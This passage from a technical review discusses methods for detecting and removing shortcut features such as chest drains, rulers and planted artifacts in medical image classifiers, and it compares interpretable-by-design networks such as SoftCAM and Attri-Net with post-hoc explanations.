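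The experiment differed from practice in three ways. The researchers used drain labels to balance the 600 radiographs, and again to choose the penalty strength and the number of directions on a separate set of 100 patients. A hospital that did not suspect that its model relied on drains would not have these labels. Drains and pneumothorax were also more strongly linked than usual. Collections such as ChestX-ray14 include pneumothorax cases without drains, and including such cases in the training data gives even ordinary training some evidence against the shortcut. Finally, the researchers froze the network, which prevented it from moving the drain information to a new direction. A similar move happened when they trained the whole network on bird images.

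### Finding a shortcut before removing it

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended a procedure called Reveal2Revise, which covers both the search for a shortcut and its removal:

1. *Reveal.* Software measures how much each internal feature contributed to the score for each image and groups images with similar patterns. People inspect the unusual groups and decide whether they reflect a shortcut.
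2. *Model.* The software computes a concept direction from a few confirmed examples and ranks the other images along it. A person checks the highest-ranked ones and corrects their labels, and the software recomputes the direction.
3. *Revise.* The developer corrects the network, for example with a reliance penalty.
4. *Re-evaluate.* The developer tests the corrected network and repeats the cycle if necessary.

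The researchers tried this on skin photographs, images from inside the digestive tract, chest X-rays from CheXpert and electrical recordings of the heart. The search found groups of melanomas with rulers in the picture and groups of benign moles with band-aids. Ranking CheXpert images by a concept direction separated those with a pacemaker from those without, with an AUROC of 0.98, and revealed pacemakers that were missing from the existing labels. The choice of layer mattered, since the same method reached only 0.70 in an early layer of that network.

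The search works less well when a shortcut is very common. When noise was added to half of the heart recordings for one condition, those recordings did not stand out as unusual, though a method that describes the typical patterns within a class did find them. Drains could pose the same problem, since relying on a feature present in most pneumothorax images may look like the normal way to recognize the disease.

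### Region guidance and feature penalties on the same images

To test the corrections, Pahde and colleagues added a dark circle, like the view through a microscope, to 20% of the melanoma images, a timestamp to 10% of the diseased digestive tract images, and extra brightness to 10% of the X-rays showing an enlarged heart. They then added the matching artifact to every test image, and the table shows the percentage of these classified correctly. The Ross penalty is the original form of region guidance, RR-ClArC penalizes the response along a concept direction, and P-ClArC removes that direction from a trained network.

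| Network and images | Ordinary training | Ross penalty | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, skin | 25 | 73 | 64 | 58 |
| VGG16, digestive tract | 67 | 96 | 95 | 88 |
| VGG16, chest | 53 | – | 82 | 78 |
| ResNet50, skin | 28 | 51 | 76 | 59 |
| ResNet50, digestive tract | 62 | 82 | 96 | 92 |
| ResNet50, chest | 44 | – | 79 | 76 |
| Transformer, skin | 27 | 59 | 31 | 30 |
| Transformer, digestive tract | 42 | 54 | 42 | 43 |
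| Transformer, chest | 25 | – | 31 | 32 |

In a direct comparison of region guidance and feature penalties on medical tasks, neither was always better. When the artifact had a location, region guidance did best on VGG16 and the transformer, while RR-ClArC did best on ResNet50. The researchers did not use region guidance for brightness, which has no location, but RR-ClArC recovered most of the lost accuracy in both convolutional networks.

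The transformer results show that low sensitivity along the concept direction doesn't guarantee that a model ignores the artifact. RR-ClArC reduced the transformer's measured sensitivity to zero on all three datasets, but accuracy hardly improved. The transformer still relied on the artifact, perhaps because the computed direction did not match how the artifact changed the activations.

The mismatch was reversed for the heart recordings, where the network came to rely much less on the noise but its sensitivity score got slightly worse. With noise added to every recording, the false positive rate for the affected condition fell from 43% to 9% with RR-ClArC and to 2% with P-ClArC.

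Saliency maps were also an unreliable guide to which correction worked best. The maps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's score back through its layers to the pixels. For ResNet50 on digestive tract images, the share of the map on the timestamp fell from 51% to 34% with RR-ClArC and to 18% with P-ClArC, but RR-ClArC gave the higher accuracy. On skin images, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 28% to 76%, but the share of the map on the dark circle fell only from 55% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at the maps would have underestimated the improvement.

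These maps measured the results of the corrections and were not an alternative to them. None of the medical studies in this section compares feature shaping with having developers inspect post-hoc maps and repair the model themselves. Reveal2Revise combines the two approaches, using post-hoc explanations to help find the shortcut that training then suppresses.

### Separating the disease from the patient's sex

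Another approach, called feature disentanglement, trains a network to represent the disease and the shortcut separately. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, February 2026) compared several ways to do this. The network reduced each image to four numbers, two that predicted the disease and two that predicted the shortcut. An added loss penalized statistical dependence between the two pairs, to keep information about the shortcut out of the disease pair.

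One medical task was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. In 95% of the training images, the patient was either a man with effusion or a woman without it, so the network could use sex as a shortcut. The other task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, on eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. The researchers also tried *rebalancing*, which shows the network the rare combinations, such as women with effusion, more often during training.

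The next table gives results for test sets in which the link between disease and shortcut was reversed. It also shows how often a simple classifier could recover the shortcut from the disease pair, where 50% is chance. Distance correlation and mutual information both measure statistical dependence.

| Training | Effusion: AUROC | Sex recovered | Drusen: AUROC | Filter recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
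| Ordinary | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combined disentanglement with rebalancing. The results on eye scans support this, but those on X-rays hardly do. For effusion, rebalancing alone reached 0.84 and the combination 0.85, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. Mutual information did equally well without rebalancing, though it needed many more training updates.

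On the X-rays, removing the information about sex added little benefit. After rebalancing alone, the disease pair still revealed the patient's sex 67% of the time, but the AUROC was almost the same as for networks with nearly all of this information removed.

Rebalancing needs some images of the rare combinations, so it could not have helped in the chest drain experiment, where the training set had no patients with only a pneumothorax or only a drain. If the link between the shortcut and the label is weaker, the model may need no correction. In a similar test on handwritten digits, none of the methods helped substantially until the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of cases.

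### Learning from a teacher trained on cleaner data

A developer may have a small set of clean images but be unable to label the shortcut in all the others. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained a teacher network on a clean 20% of the data and a student network on the rest, which contained a planted shortcut. They attached a small classifier to each layer of both networks. The student learned from the labels and from an added loss that penalized differences between its predictions and the teacher's at every layer.

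They compared the layers because shortcuts appeared at different depths. In networks trained without a teacher, a faint noise pattern caused overconfidence in the earliest layers, while a small square did so mainly in later ones. Matching only the teacher's final output would leave the network freer to use the shortcut in earlier layers.

The tests included detecting skin cancer and detecting pneumothorax in CheXpert images. The researchers compared how often a network detected the disease in images that followed the planted shortcut and in images that broke it. The table shows the difference in percentage points when the shortcut always matched the label in training.

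| Images and shortcut | Ordinary training | Taught student | Trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, noise | 100 | 38 | 13 |
| Chest, square in a fixed place | 100 | 8 | 2 |
| Chest, square in varying places | 99 | 4 | 2 |
| Skin, noise | 100 | 7 | 41 |
| Skin, square in a fixed place | 78 | 3 | 6 |
| Skin, square in varying places | 84 | 7 | 5 |

A gap of 100 points means the network detected every case of the disease that followed the link and none that broke it. The method reduced the gap in every test, but it helped least with noise on chest X-rays. Boland and colleagues suspect that noise also destroys texture that networks need to detect the disease. This may be why even a network trained on clean data had gaps when tested on images with added noise.

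The tests also included radiographs from another institution and a second collection of skin images. In many cases, the student performed about as well as a network trained on clean data, including on these outside images. However, "clean" meant only that the images had no planted marks. The pneumothorax images may still have included chest drains. If so, the teacher could have learned to rely on the drains and passed this on to the student.

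### Silencing features after training

If retraining is impractical, a developer can suppress features in the finished network. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a conference paper from April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues did this with the colored patches in ISIC images. The patches are common beside benign lesions but appear beside only 0.5% of malignant ones. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the network's final layer, then set to zero the 1% of features most correlated with the patches, leaving the classifier itself unchanged.

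With 25 labeled images from each of the four groups, a ResNet50's worst-group accuracy rose from 33.5% to 74.9%, and its average group accuracy from 71.6% to 83.0%. Worst-group accuracy was almost as high (74.3%) when the labeled images showed only benign lesions with and without patches, so the researchers did not need the rare images of cancers with patches to identify the features.

The gain was smaller for AlexNet, an older network, whose worst-group accuracy rose from 38.6% to 52.8%. With 200 labeled images per group, silencing features brought AlexNet to 58.9%, compared with 66.1% for retraining its last layer on balanced data. Silencing works only if the network has already learned enough about the disease. Pahde and colleagues point out that editing a finished model doesn't let it learn another way to make the diagnosis.

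### What a developer needs to know and label

The methods differ in how much a developer has to know about the shortcut before starting.

| Study | Must someone name the shortcut first? | Labels needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, spurious instructions | No, but the tuning assumed drains | Drain labels for balancing and tuning | Real drains, same collection |
| Pahde and colleagues | No | People review suspicious groups and correct image labels | Planted artifacts, same collections |
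| Müller and Berens | Yes | Shortcut label for every training image | Patient sex and a planted filter, same collections |
| Boland and colleagues | Not in the student's data | A subset free of the shortcut | Planted marks, including tests on outside images |
| Ahsan and colleagues | Yes | As few as 25 images per group | Real colored patches, same collection |

None of the five studies shows that a network corrected for a real shortcut works better at another hospital. Only Boland and colleagues tested on images from another institution, and they used planted shortcuts. Testing at another hospital matters because a network can stop using one shortcut and still rely on others that every image in the collection shares.

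Using a teacher also doesn't fully solve the problem of unknown shortcuts. Nobody has to label the student's images, but someone has to choose images for the teacher that don't contain the shortcut, which is hard without knowing what the shortcut is.

### When the penalized feature is also evidence

Suppressing a shortcut can also remove useful information if the network encodes the two in similar ways. Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage. In melanoma, for example, the colors that suggest cancer may overlap with natural variation in skin tone. In their experiments, P-ClArC lowered VGG16's accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%. The reactive version, which applies the correction only to selected images, kept it at 84%. This helps less when an image does contain the artifact, because the correction still removes any other information the network encodes in the same direction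 as the artifact.

The feature may also be real evidence. Boland and colleagues note that disentanglement assumes the removed features are irrelevant to the task, which may not be true. A patient's sex can affect the probability of a disease, and a pacemaker is a sign of heart trouble even though it doesn't enlarge the heart. The spurious instructions in the drain experiment also told the language model to count findings that merely tend to occur with pneumothorax. These could include a broken rib, which is a good reason to look for a collapsed lung.

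Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a pacemaker. Of these, 40% have an enlarged heart, compared with 10% of the other patients. If an X-ray is too unclear to show the heart's size, the best estimate is 40% for a patient with a pacemaker and 10% for one without. A classifier that cannot use the pacemaker has to give both patients the overall rate, 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%, and so underestimates the risk for the patient with the pacemaker. But at another hospital where pacemakers and enlarged hearts are unrelated and 13% of all patients have an enlarged heart, 13% is the right estimate for both.

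## Can a classifier be built so that its map is its calculation?

Region guidance and reliance penalties change what a network learns but usually keep its design, so anyone who wants a heatmap still has to compute one afterwards. Other researchers change the design so that the network first produces a map and then calculates the score from that map alone.

The best-known argument for such designs is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019). Rudin argues that no separate explanation can match a black box on every input, because it would then be the same model and nobody would need the black box. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Saliency maps also don't show how the network uses the regions they highlight. In Rudin's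 example, one photograph's maps for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. Her evidence comes mostly from tabular data. For example, three rules about age, sex and earlier offenses predicted re-arrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability do not reduce accuracy. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

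### SoftCAM

Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, converts an ordinary convolutional network into one that calculates its scores from maps:

1. Remove the global average pooling and the linear classifier, and keep the convolutional layers.
2. Add one 1×1 filter for each class. At each grid cell, the filter multiplies the activations of all the channels by its weights and adds them up. The results form an evidence map for that class.
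3. Average each evidence map over its cells to get the class score.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities.

An image of 512 by 512 pixels gives a grid of 16 by 16 cells, so each cell adds 1/256 of its value to the score.

Converting a network such as ResNet-50 to SoftCAM changes only the order of the arithmetic, because SoftCAM applies the class weights before averaging instead of after. As with a class activation map, the order doesn't affect the result, so both versions give the same predictions and maps if they have the same weights.

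The chest X-ray results fit this account. The share of positive evidence inside the pneumonia boxes averaged 0.525 for Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.526 for SoftCAM. However, Berens did not compare SoftCAM with plain class activation maps.

VGG-16 changes more in the conversion because its head has several layers with nonlinear steps between them. SoftCAM applies these layers to each cell separately and then averages the results. Suppose a head returns the amount by which its input exceeds 2, or 0 otherwise, and two cells have activations of 4 and 0. Averaging first gives 2, so the output is 0. Applying the head first gives 2 and 0, which average to 1. The converted VGG-16 is therefore a different network, with an exact map that the original lacked.

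### Penalties on the map

The evidence map is an output of the forward pass, so training can penalize it without computing the gradient of a gradient. A *lasso* penalty adds up the absolute values in the maps. It pushes large and small values toward zero with equal force, so weak evidence tends to disappear and the map becomes sparse. A *ridge* penalty pushes less as a value gets smaller, so it leaves many small values in place.

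Both penalties also reduce an ambiguity in the maps. The probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so a cell with evidence of 5 for disease and 3 for no disease has the same effect on them as a cell with 2 and 0. The disease map is much brighter in the first case, even though the extra 3 in each class cancels out. The lasso penalty is 8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it pushes training toward the second.

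### Accuracy and localization

Berens tested SoftCAM on retinal photographs (for diabetic eye disease), cross-sectional retinal scans (for drusen) and chest X-rays (for pneumonia). The table shows accuracy in percent. "Sparse" means training with the lasso penalty.

| Network and images | Ordinary | SoftCAM | Sparse SoftCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, retinal photographs | 90.7 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| VGG-16, retinal scans | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
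| VGG-16, chest X-rays | 95.2 | 95.7 | 95.3 |
| ResNet-50, retinal photographs | 89.9 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-50, retinal scans | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 95.3 | 94.2 | 94.1 |

The conversion reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. Accuracy fell most for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, from 95.3% to 94.2% without a penalty and to 94.1% with the lasso. Without a penalty, the converted network can compute exactly the same functions as the ordinary one, so the drop to 94.2% probably reflects chance differences between training runs.

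To measure localization, Berens divided each map into squares of 33 by 33 pixels and counted how many of the 15 brightest overlapped a region that clinicians had marked. For the deletion test, the software hid the same squares, and lower scores are again better. The next table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Map | Photographs: overlap | Photographs: deletion | Scans: overlap | Scans: deletion | Chest: overlap | Chest: deletion |
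|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| SoftCAM | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Sparse SoftCAM | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The sparse maps overlapped best with the marked regions on all three kinds of image, but the size of their lead on the retinal scans is uncertain. On those scans, each of the five post-hoc methods has the same published overlap score for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. This is very unlikely for two different networks and suggests a copying error.

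On the chest X-rays, the best penalty depended on the goal. For ResNet-50, the lasso raised the share of evidence inside the boxes from 0.526 to 0.654, but lowered a score for how fully the map covered them from 0.251 to 0.182. The ridge penalty lowered the share to 0.440 and raised the coverage score to 0.316. A sparse map therefore suits small retinal lesions better than pneumonia, which can fill much of a lung.

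On retinal photographs, the two SoftCAM versions of ResNet-50 had the worst deletion scores of the seven methods, and guided backpropagation had the best. The deletion scores therefore do not show that a built-in map is always more faithful. They are also not directly comparable, because the post-hoc maps came from the ordinary network and the SoftCAM maps came from the converted ones. Testing Grad-CAM and the other post-hoc methods on the converted networks would have been fairer.

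### Attri-Net

Attri-Net, which gave the most balanced results in the earlier tests with planted artefacts, builds its map from a question about the image: what would have to change for the disease to disappear? Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, describe the calculation as follows:

1. A generator network receives a chest X-ray and a code for one finding, such as an enlarged heart. It returns a map of changes to the pixels.
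2. Adding the map to the X-ray gives a counterfactual image, which should look like an X-ray without the finding. During training, a second network tries to tell these images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
3. A penalty keeps the changes small. It is twice as strong for patients without the finding, whose images should need almost no change.
4. The software averages the map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which reduces an image of 320 by 320 pixels to 100 numbers.
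5. A logistic regression classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability.

Suppose three blocks have values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 and weights of 5, −2 and 1, and all other blocks have a value of zero. The weighted sum is 2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 2, which gives a probability of 88%. The displayed map multiplies the changes by the weights but keeps only positive values, so a doctor would not see the −0.2. The map also has finer detail than the classifier receives, so if positive and negative changes within a block cancel, it can show evidence that has no effect on the prediction.

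The researchers also trained a version with region guidance. Few images had boxes marking the finding, so for the others they combined all the available boxes for the same finding into one mask. This works best for organs such as the heart, which is in roughly the same place in every patient. The table compares the results on three collections, with five findings in each. "Inside" is the share of the map within the marked disease. SHAP had the highest "Inside" share among the five post-hoc methods tested on the ResNet-50.

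| Network | CheXpert: AUROC | CheXpert: inside | ChestX-ray8: AUROC | ChestX-ray8: inside | VinDr-CXR: AUROC | VinDr-CXR: inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with SHAP | 0.875 | 0.219 | 0.778 | 0.278 | 0.764 | 0.067 |
| Attri-Net | 0.873 | 0.207 | 0.779 | 0.158 | 0.789 | 0.075 |
| Attri-Net, guided | 0.848 | 0.400 | 0.774 | 0.327 | 0.773 | 0.156 |

Attri-Net ranked patients about as well as the ResNet-50, but without guidance its maps located disease no better overall than SHAP's. Guidance roughly doubled the share of each map that fell inside the marked regions and slightly lowered the AUROC. The researchers suggest that the unguided network may have scored higher by using irrelevant features that guidance removed, although the added constraint could also have made the disease harder to learn.

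Attri-Net did much better on another measure. The researchers put the maps of one patient with a finding and three without it into a grid. The map of the patient with the finding held 68% to 95% of the grid's total value, compared with 25% for an even split. This result follows partly from the design, because training makes the maps small for patients without the finding. The researchers also chose the patients about whom the network was most confident, and it calculates that confidence from the map.

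### Planted shortcuts

Attri-Net's design does not stop it from learning a shortcut. In the earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, it learned to use the planted artefacts, as did the ResNet-50. Its maps highlighted both the artefact and signs of an enlarged heart, while SHAP maps of the ResNet-50 tended to highlight only the artefact. The researchers note that the two networks may have made their decisions differently.

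The 2024 study added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the CheXpert images with an enlarged heart. Attri-Net learns an average map for each finding during training, and the text was clearly readable in the map for enlarged hearts, where 74.7% of the text's pixels were among the top 10%. Faint text also appeared in the average map for edema. The researchers had not linked the text to edema directly, but they suggest that the two conditions are correlated. A developer could notice such a cue without suspecting it beforehand, which is an advantage over checking individual heatmaps.

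Establishing what the classifier relies on requires reading its weights alongside the average map. The generator learns to remove whatever distinguishes patients with a finding from those without it, so the text would appear in the map even if the classifier gave those blocks little weight.

When the researchers added guidance that excluded the text, the figure fell from 74.7% to 0.2%. However, they measured this on the kind of map the guidance had penalized, and did not report whether adding or erasing the text still changed the predictions. It might have, because the generator processes the whole image and could detect the text in the corner, then record it as a larger change to the heart.

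### Where the exactness ends

In both designs, the final step from map to score is exact. But a deep network computes the map, and a cell's value can depend on distant pixels. A SoftCAM cell over the lung edge may be bright because of a chest drain elsewhere in the image, just as in a Grad-CAM map. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, point out that "inherently interpretable" networks often constrain only one part and leave the rest a black box. They compare this to early attention models for text, which took an exact weighted sum of internal representations, but only after earlier layers had mixed information between words.

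BagNets, an older design that SoftCAM builds on, avoid much of this problem by computing the evidence for each location from a small patch of the image. SoftCAM dropped this restriction so that it could convert standard networks. Berens acknowledges that SoftCAM's maps are coarse and that the networks draw on large areas of the image.

Even a correctly located map doesn't show which property of the region mattered. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with ProtoPNet, a network that Rudin helped develop. ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing its patches with patches from training images, called prototypes, and shows the user the best matches. The researchers applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves traces that people can hardly see, to photographs of 100 bird species and trained the network on these along with uncompressed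 photographs of other species. When they showed it uncompressed photographs of the 100 species, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The network had relied partly on the compression, but its explanations showed only matching parts of birds.

A radiograph's contrast could mislead in the same way. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have exposed the shortcut in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. That is plausible for a printed word or a metal marker. But most cells of that network's grid were each enough to identify the hospital, and an exact map of such a diffuse cue might have covered the lungs along with the rest of the image.

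### A reply to Rudin

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) objects that an interpretable model is also a simplification, because it simplifies the disease just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies another model. Oh argues that people who accept an interpretable model's imperfect match with reality can also accept an imperfect post-hoc explanation, provided they know its limits and test what it suggests. In Oh's main example, researchers used explanations of a network trained on pancreas tissue to hypothesize that fat cells lie closer to the hormone-producing islets in people with type 2 diabetes. They then measured the distances, and a statistical analysis supported the hypothesis.

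The reply works for research, where a misleading map wastes some time and a later measurement can correct the mistake. A radiologist deciding about one patient has no such measurement to rely on, so Rudin's concern about high-stakes decisions remains. But a built-in map needs testing too, as Jacovi and Goldberg insisted in their response to Rudin.

SoftCAM also shows how hard Rudin's proposed rule would be to apply to images. A ResNet-50 with the same weights makes the same predictions before and after conversion, so a regulator would have to ban one version as a black box and approve the other as interpretable. Rudin does allow for a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. A converted ResNet-50 belongs near the lightly constrained end, because its last step is a simple average but the layers before it are as opaque as they were.
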